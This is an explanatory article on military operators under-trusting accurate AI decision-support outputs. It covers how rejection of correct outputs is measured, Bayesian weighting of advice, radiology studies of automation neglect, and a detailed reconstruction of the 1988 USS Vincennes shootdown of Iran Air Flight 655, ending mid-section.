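# Under-trust of accurate AI outputs by military operators

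## What under-trust is and how it is measured

Under-trust means trusting a system less than its accuracy warrants. In armed forces, the system is increasingly decision-support software, which gives a person an identification, warning, prediction or plan to accept or reject. When the person rejects a correct output, the force loses any benefit it could have provided. Psychologists and engineers were studying under-trust and its opposite, over-trust, well before current AI. Most of their evidence comes from surveys and simulations, and very little from operations.

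*A Framework of Automation Use* (Dzindolet, Beck and colleagues, 2001), a report for the US Army Research Laboratory, describes a task that shows the failure clearly. A student looks for about three-quarters of a second at a photograph of terrain at Fort Sill, an Army post in Oklahoma. The photograph may contain a camouflaged soldier. A program that scans the photograph for contrasts then displays either "present" with a red circle or "absent" with a green one, and the student answers whether a soldier is there. If a soldier is there and the program displays "present", a student who noticed nobody and still answers that the picture is empty has rejected a correct output.

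Nadibaidze, Bode and Zhang (2024), in *AI in Military Decision Support Systems*, sort these systems into those that organise and present data, those that predict, and those that recommend a course of action. A tactical commander might receive a suggestion about which weapon to use, operational staff a ranked list of detected targets, and strategic planners an early warning or a simulation of an adversary's response. As of September 2024, most of the reported examples were operational or tactical. Project Maven, which the US Defense Department set up in 2017, applies computer vision to drone footage and points analysts to objects and unusual activity. "Operator" here covers everyone who must act on such an output, from the analyst or pilot to the commander. In theory these people keep the final decision on the use of force and can select, authorise or veto a target, which means they can also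 reject a correct output.

### Trust and reliance

*Trust in automation*, a 2004 review by Lee and See, defines trust as the attitude that an agent (human or machine) will help a person achieve their goals when the situation is uncertain and the person is vulnerable. Reliance is what the person then does. With a decision-support system, this means accepting or rejecting the output.

Operators' trust in a system often does not match their reliance on it. In Lee and See's account, beliefs about a system shape the attitude of trust, trust shapes the intention to rely on the system, and operators act on that intention only if circumstances allow. An operator who trusts a system may have no time to engage it, or may find that engaging it takes more effort than it saves. Workload and self-confidence can also keep a trusting operator from relying on it. Raees and Papangelis (2026) point out in *From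 Trust to Appropriate Reliance* that people also sometimes have to rely on a system they do not much trust.

Researchers measure trust in very different ways. *Trusted Partners* (Konaev, Huang and Chahal, 2021), a brief on military human-machine teams, lists questionnaires, observed behaviour (whether the person takes the advice) and bodily signals such as brain activity. An officer who reports low trust in a targeting aid is describing an attitude, and might still accept a correct output from that aid when on duty and short of time. Raees and Papangelis reviewed 22 experiments on reliance and concluded that ratings of trust and confidence do not necessarily reveal whether people rely on AI appropriately. Researchers also cannot infer distrust from a rejection alone, because the officer may have been rushed or had a better source of information.

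### Four outcomes and the words for them

An operator can accept or reject an AI output, which may be correct or wrong. Under-trust leads operators to reject correct outputs, and over-trust leads them to accept wrong ones. Measuring only one of these errors shows little about how well an operator judges outputs, because an operator can avoid the first by accepting everything and the second by rejecting everything.

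*Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) uses the term "incorrect self-reliance" for cases where someone whose first decision was wrong rejects correct advice. The phrase is clumsy but useful as a reminder that an operator who rejects an output is relying on something else, usually their own judgement.

In 1997 Parasuraman and Riley distinguished use, misuse, disuse and abuse of automation. Use means voluntarily turning automation on or off. Misuse is over-reliance, which can result in poor monitoring and biased decisions. Disuse is neglect or underuse, which they say is commonly caused by false alarms. Abuse occurs when designers and managers automate a function without due regard for its effect on human performance. Disuse is the closest of these to under-trust, but it describes behaviour and is broader. It also includes the paper-mill operators mentioned by Lee and See, who rejected automated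 controllers altogether.

Calibrated trust matches what the system can do. Lee and See credit the idea of calibration to earlier work by Muir and by Lee and Moray, and they add a second property, resolution, which is how finely a person's trust tracks differences in the system's capability. For example, if a detector is right 95% of the time in daylight and 60% at night, an operator who treats it as 80% reliable around the clock under-trusts it by day and over-trusts it by night. An average over the whole week could still look like good calibration.

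The term "algorithm aversion" comes from research on forecasting. In *Algorithm Aversion*, Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015) found that people often chose a human forecaster over a more accurate statistical algorithm, especially after seeing the algorithm perform. Because the term implies a comparison, an experiment needs a human adviser as well as an algorithm to show that people object to algorithms in particular and not to advice in general.

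Automation bias is the opposite tendency. Mosier and Skitka coined the term in 1996 for the use of automated cues as a "heuristic replacement for vigilant information seeking and processing" (quoted by Dzindolet and colleagues). Military writers have given over-trust a lot of attention. Christianson, Cooke and Herdt, two of them serving US officers, write mostly about excessive trust in *Miscalibration of Trust in Human Machine Teaming* (2023), though they also warn that badly calibrated operators will fail to capitalise on what AI offers. Over-trust can be hard to isolate as a cause even in the incidents that prompt such concern. CNAS (2017), a Washington think tank, attributes the Patriot air-defence system's shooting down of two friendly aircraft in 2003 to a complex mix of human and machine failures. Experimental studies also measure over-reliance more often than under-reliance. Of the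 22 studies that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, 13 reported a measure of over-reliance and 8 a measure of under-reliance.

### Which rejections to count

If an operator has already decided that a radar track is hostile and the system then displays "hostile", a final answer of "hostile" does not show whether the operator accepted the output. They may have weighed it carefully or never looked at it. For this reason, *Knowing About Knowing* (Gaole He, Kuiper and Gadiraju, 2023) restricts its measure of appropriate reliance to cases where the person's initial answer differs from the system's.

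Under-trust needs a narrower count still. The relevant cases are correct outputs that contradicted the operator's first judgement, because only there does the operator have both something to change and good reason to change it:

$$\text{rejection rate} = \frac{\text{correct contradicting outputs that the operator rejected}}{\text{all correct contradicting outputs}}$$

This is one minus relative AI reliance (RAIR), which Schemmer and colleagues introduced in 2023. *How Performance Pressure Influences AI-Assisted Decision Making* (2024) defines RAIR as the fraction of cases in which the person ended up right, out of those in which the person was wrong at first and the advice was correct. Ten of the 22 studies in Raees and Papangelis's review report RAIR.

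An invented example with ten trials shows the effect of using other denominators. In each trial, an operator classifies a vehicle as hostile or not, sees the system's output, and may then revise the classification.

| Trials | First judgement | System's output | What the operator does |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–4 | right | correct | keeps the answer |
| 5–6 | wrong | correct | switches to the output |
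| 7–8 | wrong | correct | keeps the answer |
| 9–10 | right | wrong | keeps the answer |

Four correct outputs contradicted the operator (trials 5 to 8), and the operator rejected two of them. The rejection rate is 50%.

Counting every disagreement, whether or not the output was correct, raises the rate to 67%, because the operator held out in four cases of six. The increase comes entirely from trials 9 and 10, where the operator was right to hold out. Eight of the reviewed studies report a "switch fraction", the share of disagreements in which people move to the system's answer. Anyone who reads a low switch fraction as a sign of under-trust makes the same mistake, because the fraction also counts disagreements in which the system was wrong.

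Counting all eight correct outputs distorts the result in the opposite direction. The rejection rate becomes two in eight, or 25%, and the apparent acceptance rate rises from 50% to 75% because four trials in which the operator simply agreed are now counted as acceptances. Raees and Papangelis give a formula for under-reliance that divides wrong final decisions despite correct advice by all initial disagreements, which yields two in six, or 33%, on these trials. One operator's behaviour therefore produces figures of 25%, 33%, 50% and 67%, and a reader who compares studies without checking the denominator may be comparing different measures.

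Measuring rejection over all correct outputs is most misleading when comparing experts with novices. If operators never abandon a right answer that the system confirms, this rate equals the share of correct outputs that contradict the operator's first judgement, multiplied by the share of those that the operator rejects. If a novice's first judgement is wrong in half of the cases where the system is correct, an expert's is wrong in a tenth, and each rejects half of the correct outputs that contradict them, the novice's measured rate is 25% and the expert's is 5%. Yet both are equally likely to reject a correct output that contradicts them.

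The Fort Sill experiment has this problem. When students saw the program's verdict before answering, their probability of error was .13 if the program was right and .27 if it was wrong. Dzindolet and colleagues use these figures to measure disuse and misuse. But the students recorded no judgement before seeing the verdict, so the correct verdicts include those on soldiers they would have spotted unaided. The .13 is therefore not a rejection rate in the sense used here, and it probably understates how often students rejected a correct verdict that contradicted their own judgement.

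Identifying the cases in which a person was initially wrong and the output was correct requires a two-step design, in which people commit to an answer, see the output and then answer again. Twenty of the 22 reviewed studies used this design. However, people who have just recorded an answer may resist the output more than people who see it first, and in much military work the output comes first, as when software nominates a target that no analyst has looked at. Counting only these cases also discards most of the data on skilled people. An expert who is initially wrong in 5% of 200 cases with correct outputs leaves only ten usable cases. If the expert rejects the output in five of them, the true rejection rate could plausibly be anywhere from about a quarter to three-quarters.

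The general literature has two further limits when applied to military operators. Twenty of the 22 studies used lay people or crowd workers, on tasks such as judging hotel reviews, classifying birds or predicting reoffending, and none of the tasks was military. Most of the tasks also had a fixed right answer. So does the question of whether a vehicle is a tank, but a recommended course of action may have no agreed right answer even afterwards. The formula therefore suits identifications and warnings much better than plans.

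### When rejecting a correct output is reasonable

Even with the right denominator, a rejected correct output does not prove under-trust, because the operator did not know that the output was correct. At best, they knew how often the system is right, how often they are right themselves, and what other evidence they could see.

Suppose an operator classifies vehicles correctly 90% of the time and the system does so 80% of the time, with independent errors. Over 100 vehicles, they will disagree about 26 times, and the operator will be right in 18 of those cases and the system in 8. If the operator cannot tell which cases are which, the best policy is to keep their own answer every time. An operator who does this will reject 100% of the system's correct contradicting outputs, even though their level of trust in the system is appropriate. If the system's accuracy is 95% instead, there will be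 about 28 disagreements over 200 vehicles, and the system will be right in 19 of them. An operator who always keeps their own answer is then making a mistake, provided that someone has told them the system's accuracy or they have had the chance to learn it.

Whether a failure to rely on an aid counts as under-trust also depends on the consequences of each kind of error. Dzindolet and colleagues describe disuse as a failure to rely on an aid when relying on it would maximise gains or minimise losses. They told the students in their study that missing a soldier and reporting one who was not there were equally serious. In the field, the two errors are seldom equally serious. An operator might sensibly decline to fire on a target identified as hostile, even when the identification is probably correct, because the target could be a friendly aircraft.

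A convincing case for under-trust therefore has to show that operators had reason to think the system was better and still preferred their own judgement. Some of the studies that Dzindolet and colleagues report come close. Students judged 200 of the Fort Sill slides, seeing the program's answer only after recording their own. They then chose whether to be paid for their own answers or the program's, in cafeteria coupons worth 50 cents for each correct decision in ten randomly chosen trials. Among those who had just learned that the program had done far better than they had, 81% chose their own answers. Ignorance of the program's accuracy cannot explain that choice. When asked to justify it in one of these experiments, 23% of the participants wrote that they did not trust the program as much as they trusted themselves. The participants were students who could earn at most five dollars, and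 each made a single choice covering all ten trials, so the 81% is not a rejection rate for individual outputs.

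## How a prior belief outweighs a correct output

How much a correct output should change an operator's belief depends on how sure the operator already was. Bayes' rule gives the right amount, and an operator who changes their belief by less than that is under-trusting the output.

### What one output is worth

The rule is easiest to use with odds. A probability of 95% is the same as odds of 19 to 1. When an output arrives, the operator multiplies the odds by a likelihood ratio, which compares how often that output appears when the track is hostile with how often it appears when the track is civilian:

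$$\text{odds of hostile after} = \text{odds of hostile before} \times \frac{P(\text{output} \mid \text{hostile})}{P(\text{output} \mid \text{civilian})}$$

Suppose an operator is 95% sure that a radar track is hostile. A system that correctly identifies 90% of hostile tracks and 90% of civilian ones labels this track "civilian". It gives that label to 90% of civilian tracks and 10% of hostile ones, so the label is nine times as likely if the track is civilian. The odds that the track is hostile therefore fall from 19:1 to 19:9, a probability of about 68%.

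The operator should therefore still think the track is probably hostile. If the operator must give a one-word answer, "hostile" is the right one on this evidence, even if the aircraft turns out to be an airliner. A single output could reverse this judgement only if it shifted the odds by a factor of more than 19, which would require a system that is right more than 95% of the time.

But the operator should be much less sure than before. If they treat the output as worth only a factor of 2, the odds fall only to 9.5 to 1, a belief of about 90%. The gap between 68% and 90% is under-trust. An experiment that recorded only the final classification would miss it, because the answer is "hostile" either way, but the gap could still change whether the operator shoots. If shooting down an airliner is nine times as bad as letting an attacker through, the operator should fire only when the odds are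 above 9 to 1. Under-trust would then lead them to shoot at 9.5 to 1, when the correct odds of 19 to 9 call for holding fire.

If a second system, equally accurate and with independent errors, also displays "civilian", the odds that the track is hostile fall by another factor of 9, to 19 to 81, and the operator should be only 19% sure that it is hostile. An operator who only halves the odds for each output is still 83% sure.

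Two outputs from the same sensor do not add up in this way, because whatever misleads one program about a radar return is likely to mislead the other. If the second program always repeats the first, it adds nothing, and the belief stays at 68%. For a case in between, suppose each program is right 90% of the time, and the second is wrong in half of the cases where the first is wrong. Both are then right on 85% of tracks and both wrong on 5%, so their agreement multiplies the odds by 17 instead of 81. The operator should be about 53% sure of "hostile". *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) analyzes the general loss from treating overlapping evidence as independent. In its model, a person who does this counts the shared part twice, and the loss disappears only when there is no overlap.

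### Discounting advice

Psychologists have a standard way to measure how far advice moves people. A participant makes a numerical estimate, sees an adviser's estimate and then gives a final one. The weight on advice is the share of the distance to the advice that the participant covers:

$$\text{weight on advice} = \frac{\text{final estimate} - \text{first estimate}}{\text{advice} - \text{first estimate}}$$

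If an analyst counts 40 vehicles in a convoy, the software counts 60 and the analyst settles on 46, the analyst has moved 6 of the 20 vehicles toward the software's count, so the weight given to its advice is 0.3. A weight of 0 means ignoring the advice and 1 means adopting it.

People usually stay closer to their own estimate than to an adviser's. *A meta-analysis of the weight of advice in decision-making* combined 129 datasets with 17,296 participants. On average, people moved 32% of the way towards the adviser's estimate when the adviser's description suggested low quality, 37% when it was neutral and 48% when it suggested high quality.

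Whether those figures are too low depends on how accurate the advisers were. *Context of advice* explains that if an adviser is at least as accurate as the judge, an ideal judge gives the advice at least half the weight, or 0.5. The ideal weight rises quickly with the adviser's accuracy. If the analyst and the software are both unbiased, their errors are independent, and the software's typical error is half the analyst's, the best weight for the software's estimate is 0.8, so the analyst in the example should have settled on 56 vehicles.

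This discounting seems to have little to do with disliking machines. *Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI* (2026) reports a forecasting experiment in which the weight on advice was 0.41 for a personal AI and 0.44 for a human expert. In *Algorithm appreciation*, Logg, Minson and Moore (2019) even found across six experiments that lay people followed advice more closely when they thought it came from an algorithm. An operator who has no aversion to algorithms can therefore still under-trust a system.

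### Defending a first judgement

An operator can lose the benefit of an output by underweighting it, or by giving it full weight when it appears and then arguing themselves back to their prior belief. The numbers in the next two examples are illustrative, not measurements of real operators.

Confirmation bias is the tendency to look for evidence that fits what one already believes, and to give that evidence too much weight. Consider the operator who, after seeing "civilian", has correctly lowered the odds that the aircraft is hostile to 19 to 9. The operator looks for more evidence and notices that the aircraft is heading towards the ship, has not answered the radio and is off the centre of its air corridor. Suppose that in these waters airliners do each of these things as often as attackers do. None of the three observations should change the odds. If the operator counts each as a factor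 of 2 in favour of "hostile", the odds rise to 152 to 9 and the belief returns to 94%. The usual military example of confirmation bias is the USS Vincennes, the American cruiser whose crew shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988.

The operator may also decide that the system is broken or that the enemy has fooled it. Some suspicion is reasonable, because a surprising output is evidence about the system as well as the track. Suppose the operator starts with a 10% suspicion that the system has a fault that makes its outputs no better than coin flips. The output "civilian" then shifts the odds by a factor of about 6 instead of 9, and the operator should end up 76% sure that the track is hostile. The operator should also raise the estimated chance of a fault to 28%, because a faulty system is more likely than a working one to contradict a well-founded belief.

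An operator makes a mistake by using that higher suspicion to discount the output that produced it. Someone who reasons "it disagrees with me, so it is probably faulty, so I can ignore it" has counted their own prior belief twice. If they redo the calculation starting from a 28% chance of a fault, they end up 84% sure that the aircraft is hostile instead of 76%. If it is actually an airliner, they will also carry an undeserved suspicion of the system over to the next track.

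Commitment can make this worse. An operator who has told a superior that a track is hostile has to admit an error to change course, perhaps after others have begun to act on the report. Two-step experiments may create a mild version of this pressure, though typing an answer into a computer is far less binding than reporting a threat to a commander. *Beyond AI advice* (2026) avoids this problem by comparing people who saw the advice from the start with a control group who never saw it. If 40% of the control group disagree with the AI on a case and only 30% of the advised group do, the advice led about a quarter of those who would have disagreed to agree.

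### How radiologists weigh AI predictions

*Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, 2026) estimated how much weight professionals give to an AI's evidence compared with their own. The study is civilian and not very new, since it first appeared in July 2023 as a working paper without peer review and used an AI model from 2019. It is still useful here because the participants were doing their own job and reported probabilities, which can be checked against Bayes' rule.

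In the experiment, 227 radiologists read chest X-rays from 324 past patients. Sometimes they saw only the X-ray, and sometimes they also saw the AI's estimated probability that an abnormality was present, the patient's clinical history, or both. The researchers judged accuracy against the pooled opinion of five experienced chest specialists, because no definitive test exists for most of the medical conditions involved.

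The AI was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists. Seeing its predictions narrowed the average gap between the radiologists' probability estimates and the AI's by 18% but did not make the radiologists more accurate on average. Their accuracy improved when the AI predicted with high confidence that an abnormality was absent and fell when its confidence was low.

To explain this, Agarwal and colleagues fitted a version of Bayes' rule with two adjustable weights:

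$$\log(\text{final odds}) = b \cdot \log(\text{likelihood ratio of AI prediction}) + d \cdot \log(\text{own odds})$$

A perfect Bayesian would give a weight of 1 to both the AI's evidence (*b*) and their own (*d*). The researchers define "automation neglect" as giving the AI's evidence less weight than one's own. They estimated the weights from radiologists' readings of the same patients with and without the AI. In the best-fitting model, *b* was 0.26 and *d* was 0.88.

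If the operator with the radar track used these weights, they would treat the output as worth a factor of only about 1.8 instead of 9. Their belief would fall from 95% to 88%, when it should fall to 68%. This only illustrates the size of the effect, since nobody estimated the weights on operators.

Before starting, the radiologists read about how the AI's performance compared with that of radiologists and saw its output on fifty example patients, so it is very unlikely that they neglected the AI because they knew nothing about it. In a survey at the end, only 16% thought it was inaccurate.

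The figure of 0.26 needs careful interpretation because the radiologists also made a second error. They treated the AI's prediction as independent of what they had seen, although both were based on the same X-ray. Someone who overestimates how much new evidence a prediction contains is right to discount it somewhat. When the researchers instead fitted a model that counts only what the AI adds to the radiologist's own reading, *b* rose to 0.53 and *d* to 1.02. That model matched the radiologists' behaviour less well, but it also shows that they underweighted the AI's prediction, giving it about half the proper weight.

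Commitment to an earlier answer cannot fully explain why the radiologists failed to benefit from AI assistance. Of the 227 radiologists, 159 never saw the same patient twice, so they had no earlier answer to defend when the AI's prediction appeared. AI assistance did not improve their average accuracy either.

### What later studies add

Kovach, Martin and Tserenjigmid (2026), in *Learning from an Unknown DGP*, found automation neglect again in a very different group. They asked 377 US residents to judge from photographs whether people were over 21, showed them an AI's verdict and let them revise their answers. Fitting the same kind of model gave weights of 0.51 for the AI and 0.78 for the participant's own view. The AI was right 76% of the time. Participants were right 62% of the time before seeing its verdict and 66% afterwards, less than a third of the improvement they would have made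 by copying it. Telling half of them how accurate the AI was made little difference to how they revised.

Kovach and colleagues also found that confident participants changed their estimates more than unsure ones when the AI disagreed, which does not fit the idea that people cling hardest to their strongest beliefs. Participants who were at least 90% sure that someone was over 21 dropped from 97.6% on average to 77.6%, while those who were only 50% to 60% sure moved by about 8 points.

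If the AI's mistakes are independent of the participant's, its error rates mean that an "under 21" verdict should cut the participant's odds that the person is 21 or over by a factor of 4. Someone at 97.6% should drop to about 91%, and someone at 55% should drop to about 23%. The nearly certain participants changed their estimates too much, and the undecided ones changed theirs much too little. A plausible reason for the overreaction is that people who said they were 97.6% sure were exaggerating and were ready to back down when challenged.

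Measuring under-trust by final answers can identify different people than measuring it by changes in belief. The average participant whose belief fell from 97.6% to 77.6% still answered "over 21" and so counts as having rejected the AI's verdict. Someone whose belief fell from 55% to 47% counts as having accepted it, despite having underweighted it far more. Kovach and colleagues report what they call suggestive evidence of the same pattern in the radiology data.

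Radiologists also reject AI findings in everyday practice, and the rate can change considerably over time. Goldsmith-Pinkham (2026), in *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology*, followed nearly 400 radiologists through more than 100,000 scans as a hospital system introduced software that detects blood clots in the lungs. They rejected 30% of the software's flags at first and 12% by the second year. Those percentages include both correct and false flags, so the fall could reflect deserved trust, growing deference or both.

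Radiologists are not generally stubborn, either. *Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings* (2026) describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists read mammograms, some of which came with a deliberately wrong AI suggestion. The wrong suggestions cut the share of correct ratings from 82% to 46% among very experienced readers, and from 80% to 20% among inexperienced ones. Members of a profession that underweights AI evidence on average can still follow it into serious errors, so the average does not predict how someone will treat a particular output.

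### When a strong prior is justified

*Behavioural responses to advice contexts* argues that participants in advice experiments would earn more if they listened more, but they bring habits from a world in which trusting too easily can do great harm. A military operator may have better reasons to hold firm than someone guessing ages from photographs, because in war some people actively try to exploit trust.

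The operator may have information that the system lacks, such as an intelligence report from an hour ago warning that attack aircraft were leaving a particular airfield. Such context helped in the radiology experiment. Giving radiologists the clinical history, which the AI did not have, brought their assessments 4% closer to the specialists' opinion. However, if the intelligence report is the reason the operator was 95% sure to begin with, that confidence already reflects it, and they cannot cite it again as a reason to ignore the output.

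Deception is a stronger argument, because it changes how much evidence the output provides. Suppose the operator has grounds to think that 40% of hostile aircraft can imitate an airliner well enough to make the system display "civilian" every time. The system would then display "civilian" for 46% of hostile aircraft, which includes the 40% that fool it and a tenth of the rest. It would still display "civilian" for 90% of real airliners, so the output should change the operator's odds by a factor of only about 2. The operator in the first example who stayed at 90%, and seemed to be under-trusting the system, would then have been right.

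An operator who had reports of such deception before the output appeared has evidence for that 40% and is reasoning well, but one who thinks of deception only after the system disagrees with them is protecting a belief. Both can give the same explanation afterwards, so an investigator would need to know what the operator had been told beforehand and whether they had raised the same doubt about outputs they agreed with.

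Conditions outside the system's training data can weaken an output just as much. A system that is right 90% of the time in testing may be right much less often against unfamiliar aircraft, in bad weather or over new terrain. If its accuracy falls to 60%, its output shifts the odds by a factor of only 1.5, and the operator should still be 93% sure of "hostile".

Operators have some reason to worry that AI targeting will fail. Mackiewicz (2026), in *AI, Human Judgment, And Decision Reliability In High‑Tempo Military Operations*, lists seven cases or groups of cases in which he says automated or AI-assisted targeting contributed to harm. The list is second-hand and loosely drawn. One entry, the 2015 strike on a hospital in Kunduz, concerns wrong coordinates, not an AI identification. A list of failures also cannot show how often a system is right, which an operator needs to know to weigh its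 next output. The list is a good reason to ask how a system performs in current conditions, but not to assume that it performs badly.

In an essay for the Modern War Institute at West Point, Thom Hawkins, who works on AI for the US Army, suggests that an inexperienced leader may defer to AI more than an "old hand who damn well knows better". He offers no data, and checking whether the experienced leader does know better would require a record of past judgements.

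A strong prior is justified only if that record supports it. An operator who says they are 95% sure an aircraft is hostile must be right about 95% of the time when they say so, and their estimate has to account for how rare hostile aircraft are. If they are right only 80% of the time, their true starting odds are 4 to 1. The same "civilian" output then lowers the odds to 4 to 9, or a 31% chance that the aircraft is hostile, so they should have accepted the output.

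## Correct data set aside aboard the USS Vincennes in 1988

On 3 July 1988 the crew of the American cruiser USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655 over the Persian Gulf, killing all 290 people aboard. They believed the aircraft, an Airbus on a routine flight to Dubai, was an Iranian F-14 fighter descending towards their ship. The ship's Aegis combat system, which links radar, computers and weapons, had correctly measured the aircraft's height and showed that it was climbing.

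Rear Admiral William Fogarty led the official investigation. In *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight 655* (1988), he compared the crew's testimony with the ship's computer tapes, which recorded the radar data and the buttons most operators pressed. The tapes did not record what the captain and his two senior advisers called up on their consoles, so nobody can check what those three looked at.

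### The seven minutes of the flight

At 06:43 UTC the Vincennes and the frigate USS Elmer Montgomery opened fire on Iranian gunboats. Four minutes later the Airbus took off from Bandar Abbas, a joint civil and military airfield. Distances in the table are in nautical miles.

| Time (UTC) | Aegis data on the aircraft | What the crew did |
|---|---|---|
| 06:47 | 47 miles away, 900 ft | An operator labels it "unknown assumed enemy" |
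| 06:50 | 34 miles, 6,160 ft, 334 knots | The identification supervisor reports a military transponder code and a possible F-14 |
| 06:51 | 29 miles, 7,000 ft, about 350 knots | An officer calls out "possible COMAIR", meaning a commercial aircraft |
| 06:52 | 20 miles, about 10,000 ft, 360 knots | The captain holds fire and the radio warnings continue |
| 06:53 | 16 miles, 11,230 ft, 371 knots | Late in this minute, an operator starts to report that the aircraft is descending |
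| 06:54:00 | 12 miles, 12,370 ft, 380 knots | The captain turns the firing key five seconds later |
| 06:54:43 | 8 miles, 13,500 ft, 383 knots | The first missile hits |

The captain, Will Rogers, had about three minutes and 40 seconds between first hearing of the aircraft as a possible threat and deciding to fire. The first report he received already described it as an F-14 closing on the ship and not answering warnings. When the officer called out "possible COMAIR", Rogers raised a hand to acknowledge it. By the time he fired, he had heard that the aircraft was using a military code, gaining speed and losing height. It had gained only about 20 knots in the last two minutes, and the reports of a military code and a descent were wrong.

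### Where the F-14 came from

A transponder answers radio queries from other stations with a code. Any aircraft could answer in Mode III, and Flight 655 did so throughout with the code 6760, as the airport tower had instructed. Airbus had never delivered an airliner equipped for Mode II. The Vincennes had intelligence that Iranian F-14s used Mode II with the code 1100, and the identification supervisor reported seeing that mode and code.

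Fogarty traced the Mode II reading to a separate panel on the supervisor's console. When the supervisor selected the airliner near Bandar Abbas, the panel began collecting transponder replies from around the airport. The collection area did not follow the aircraft unless the operator moved it by hand, and the supervisor left it in place for almost 90 seconds. Atmospheric conditions were carrying radio signals unusually far that day, so the code could have come from a military aircraft on the ground. The main Aegis computer, which matched each reply to a particular track, never attached a Mode II code to the airliner.

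The misidentification therefore probably began with an operator accepting a misleading reading, which is closer to over-trust than to under-trust. Several people also believed that the ship's signals intelligence section had announced an F-14. The section's operator denied it, but Fogarty thought the section had probably raised the first alert. If it had not, some of the crew were treating one mistaken reading as two independent reports.

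### The descent that never happened

The reports that the aircraft was descending came mainly from the tactical information coordinator, a petty officer who passed data about aircraft to the senior officers over an internal voice circuit. His console would have shown it climbing steadily. General George Crist, who headed US Central Command and endorsed the investigation, concluded that the coordinator could not have been reading from the console.

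A Navy psychiatrist and a physiologist offered an explanation they called "scenario fulfilment", in which a person convinced that an event is under way unconsciously distorts new information to fit it. The coordinator was sure that an F-14 was attacking. He used every gap on the circuit to warn his superiors, who he feared were distracted by the gunboats, and by the end he was shouting. Scenario fulfilment goes further than the failure in the Bayesian account, where an operator reads an output correctly but gives it too little weight, because the operator does not take in the correct output at all.

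The explanation is plausible but unproven. The two specialists arrived after the hearings had closed, and Fogarty accepted their view only tentatively, writing that the coordinator "appears to have" distorted the data. He also suggested more simply that the coordinator read out only distances and his listeners took them for heights, or that the coordinator mixed up the two numbers. The figures fit this well, because in the last half-minute the distance in miles was close to the height in thousands of feet. "Twelve, eleven, ten" would have sounded like an aircraft dropping from 12,000 feet to 10,000. Crist described the reported descent as 1,000 feet per mile, the rate this mistake would produce.

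A reused track number is another possible source of confusion. Aegis first gave the airliner track number 4474, then switched to 4131, the number assigned by a nearby frigate, the USS Sides. At 06:51 a British warship's data link assigned 4474 to a friendly aircraft more than 100 miles away, flying at 448 knots. The identification supervisor later remembered the airliner flying at 445 knots. Fogarty found that the two aircraft never shared a number at the same time and ruled out a mix-up in the data link. An operator could still have called up the old number by habit, although there is no direct evidence that the coordinator did.

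What happened is harder to establish because the crew's memories may be unreliable. Several recalled a height of 7,800 feet at around the time of firing, but Aegis recorded that height only about half a minute after the missile struck, when the aircraft was falling into the sea. Some witnesses may have remembered a real reading but misremembered when they saw it. Fogarty's list of the channels the ship recorded also doesn't include the internal circuit that carried the coordinator's warnings.

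The first public account was false. Admiral William Crowe, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, said the aircraft had been diving from between 7,000 and 9,000 feet, outside its air corridor and at more than 500 miles an hour, as the Los Angeles Times recalled in *Initial Information on Iran Airbus Crash Found Critically Inaccurate*.

Aboard the Sides, some of the crew read similar data correctly. Two of them judged from the transponder code and altitude that the track was a regular Iran Air flight. They said they told the officer directing the ship's weapons, who did not remember hearing it. Their captain also decided that the aircraft was no threat. He was under less pressure to assume the worst because its course would take it past his ship.

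### Fear, time and the screens

The crew of the Vincennes had good reasons to expect an attack. In May 1987 an Iraqi aircraft hit the frigate USS Stark, whose commander had not fired on the aircraft because he did not consider it a threat. The attack killed American sailors, and US commanders in the Gulf then received revised rules stressing that they did not have to wait for an enemy to shoot first. Iran had moved F-14s to Bandar Abbas a week before the shootdown, and intelligence reports warned of an attack over the Fourth of July weekend. Fogarty lists the Stark attack among 16 grounds for the captain's decision.

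The gun battle took up much of the attention that might have gone to checking the aircraft's identity. At 06:50 one of the ship's two main guns jammed, and the crew turned the ship hard at 30 knots to keep the other gun pointed at the gunboats. Books and loose equipment fell from the desks in the combat information centre, the darkened room where the crew directed the fighting. The captain kept his display on the gunboats, which he considered the more immediate danger.

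The displays made a wrong altitude report harder to catch. The large screens in front of the senior officers showed each track's position, course and speed, but could not show its altitude in real time. Officers had to look down at a small console read-out to find it. The captain usually left the read-outs to his operators. His air-warfare adviser had one in front of him but did not use it to check the reported descent. The adviser later testified that "data to me doesn't mean anything, because I reacted to people" he knew to be reliable.

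The screens could also make normal behaviour look suspicious. The airliner's corridor was 20 miles wide, but the adviser's screen showed it as a single line. The captain thought it unusual that the aircraft was three or four miles from the centre, although it was well inside the corridor.

A change in the watch organisation had weakened another check. The captain had given the adviser's post to an officer he trusted highly, which left a less experienced officer as the ship's own air-warfare coordinator. According to the medical specialists, the petty officer saw this coordinator as a weak leader and took on a leading role. His superiors then accepted his reports without checking them.

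### Whether the correct data would have prevented the shootdown

The senior officers who reviewed the case disagreed about how much the errors mattered. Fogarty wrote that if the captain had relied only on Aegis data, he "might not have engaged". Crist thought the last report of a rapid descent might have been pivotal. Crowe doubted that the altitude was decisive, since an aircraft at 13,000 feet and nine miles away could still attack. He thought the crew would probably have done the same without the F-14 label, because the track would still have been an assumed enemy.

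Crowe has a point about the remaining evidence, because even with the transponder code and the descent corrected, the captain faced an unidentified aircraft that had left a partly military airfield during a battle, was flying straight towards him and ignored repeated warnings. A Mode III code was little reassurance, since Iranian military aircraft also used it and sometimes followed commercial routes. Height was more informative, and Fogarty called it one of the most useful indicators that an aircraft had no hostile intent. A correct report that the aircraft was climbing steadily would at least have removed one sign of an attack in progress.

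The false report of a descent may not have reached the captain before he decided to fire, so the case cannot support a confident claim that one misread number caused the 290 deaths. Crowe put the first report 20 to 30 seconds before the decision. But the coordinator remembered no change in height between 15 and 11 miles, and the tapes show that the aircraft passed 11 miles at about the time the captain turned the key or a few seconds later. The captain testified that he had heard of a descent before firing, so the coordinator may have misremembered the distance.

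### Whether Aegis identified an airliner

Writers on AI now cite the shootdown as an example of algorithm aversion. In *What is Human in Judgment*, a study of how military cadets respond to algorithmic advice, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) write that Aegis "correctly identified the aircraft as a civilian airliner" and that the crew rejected this output.

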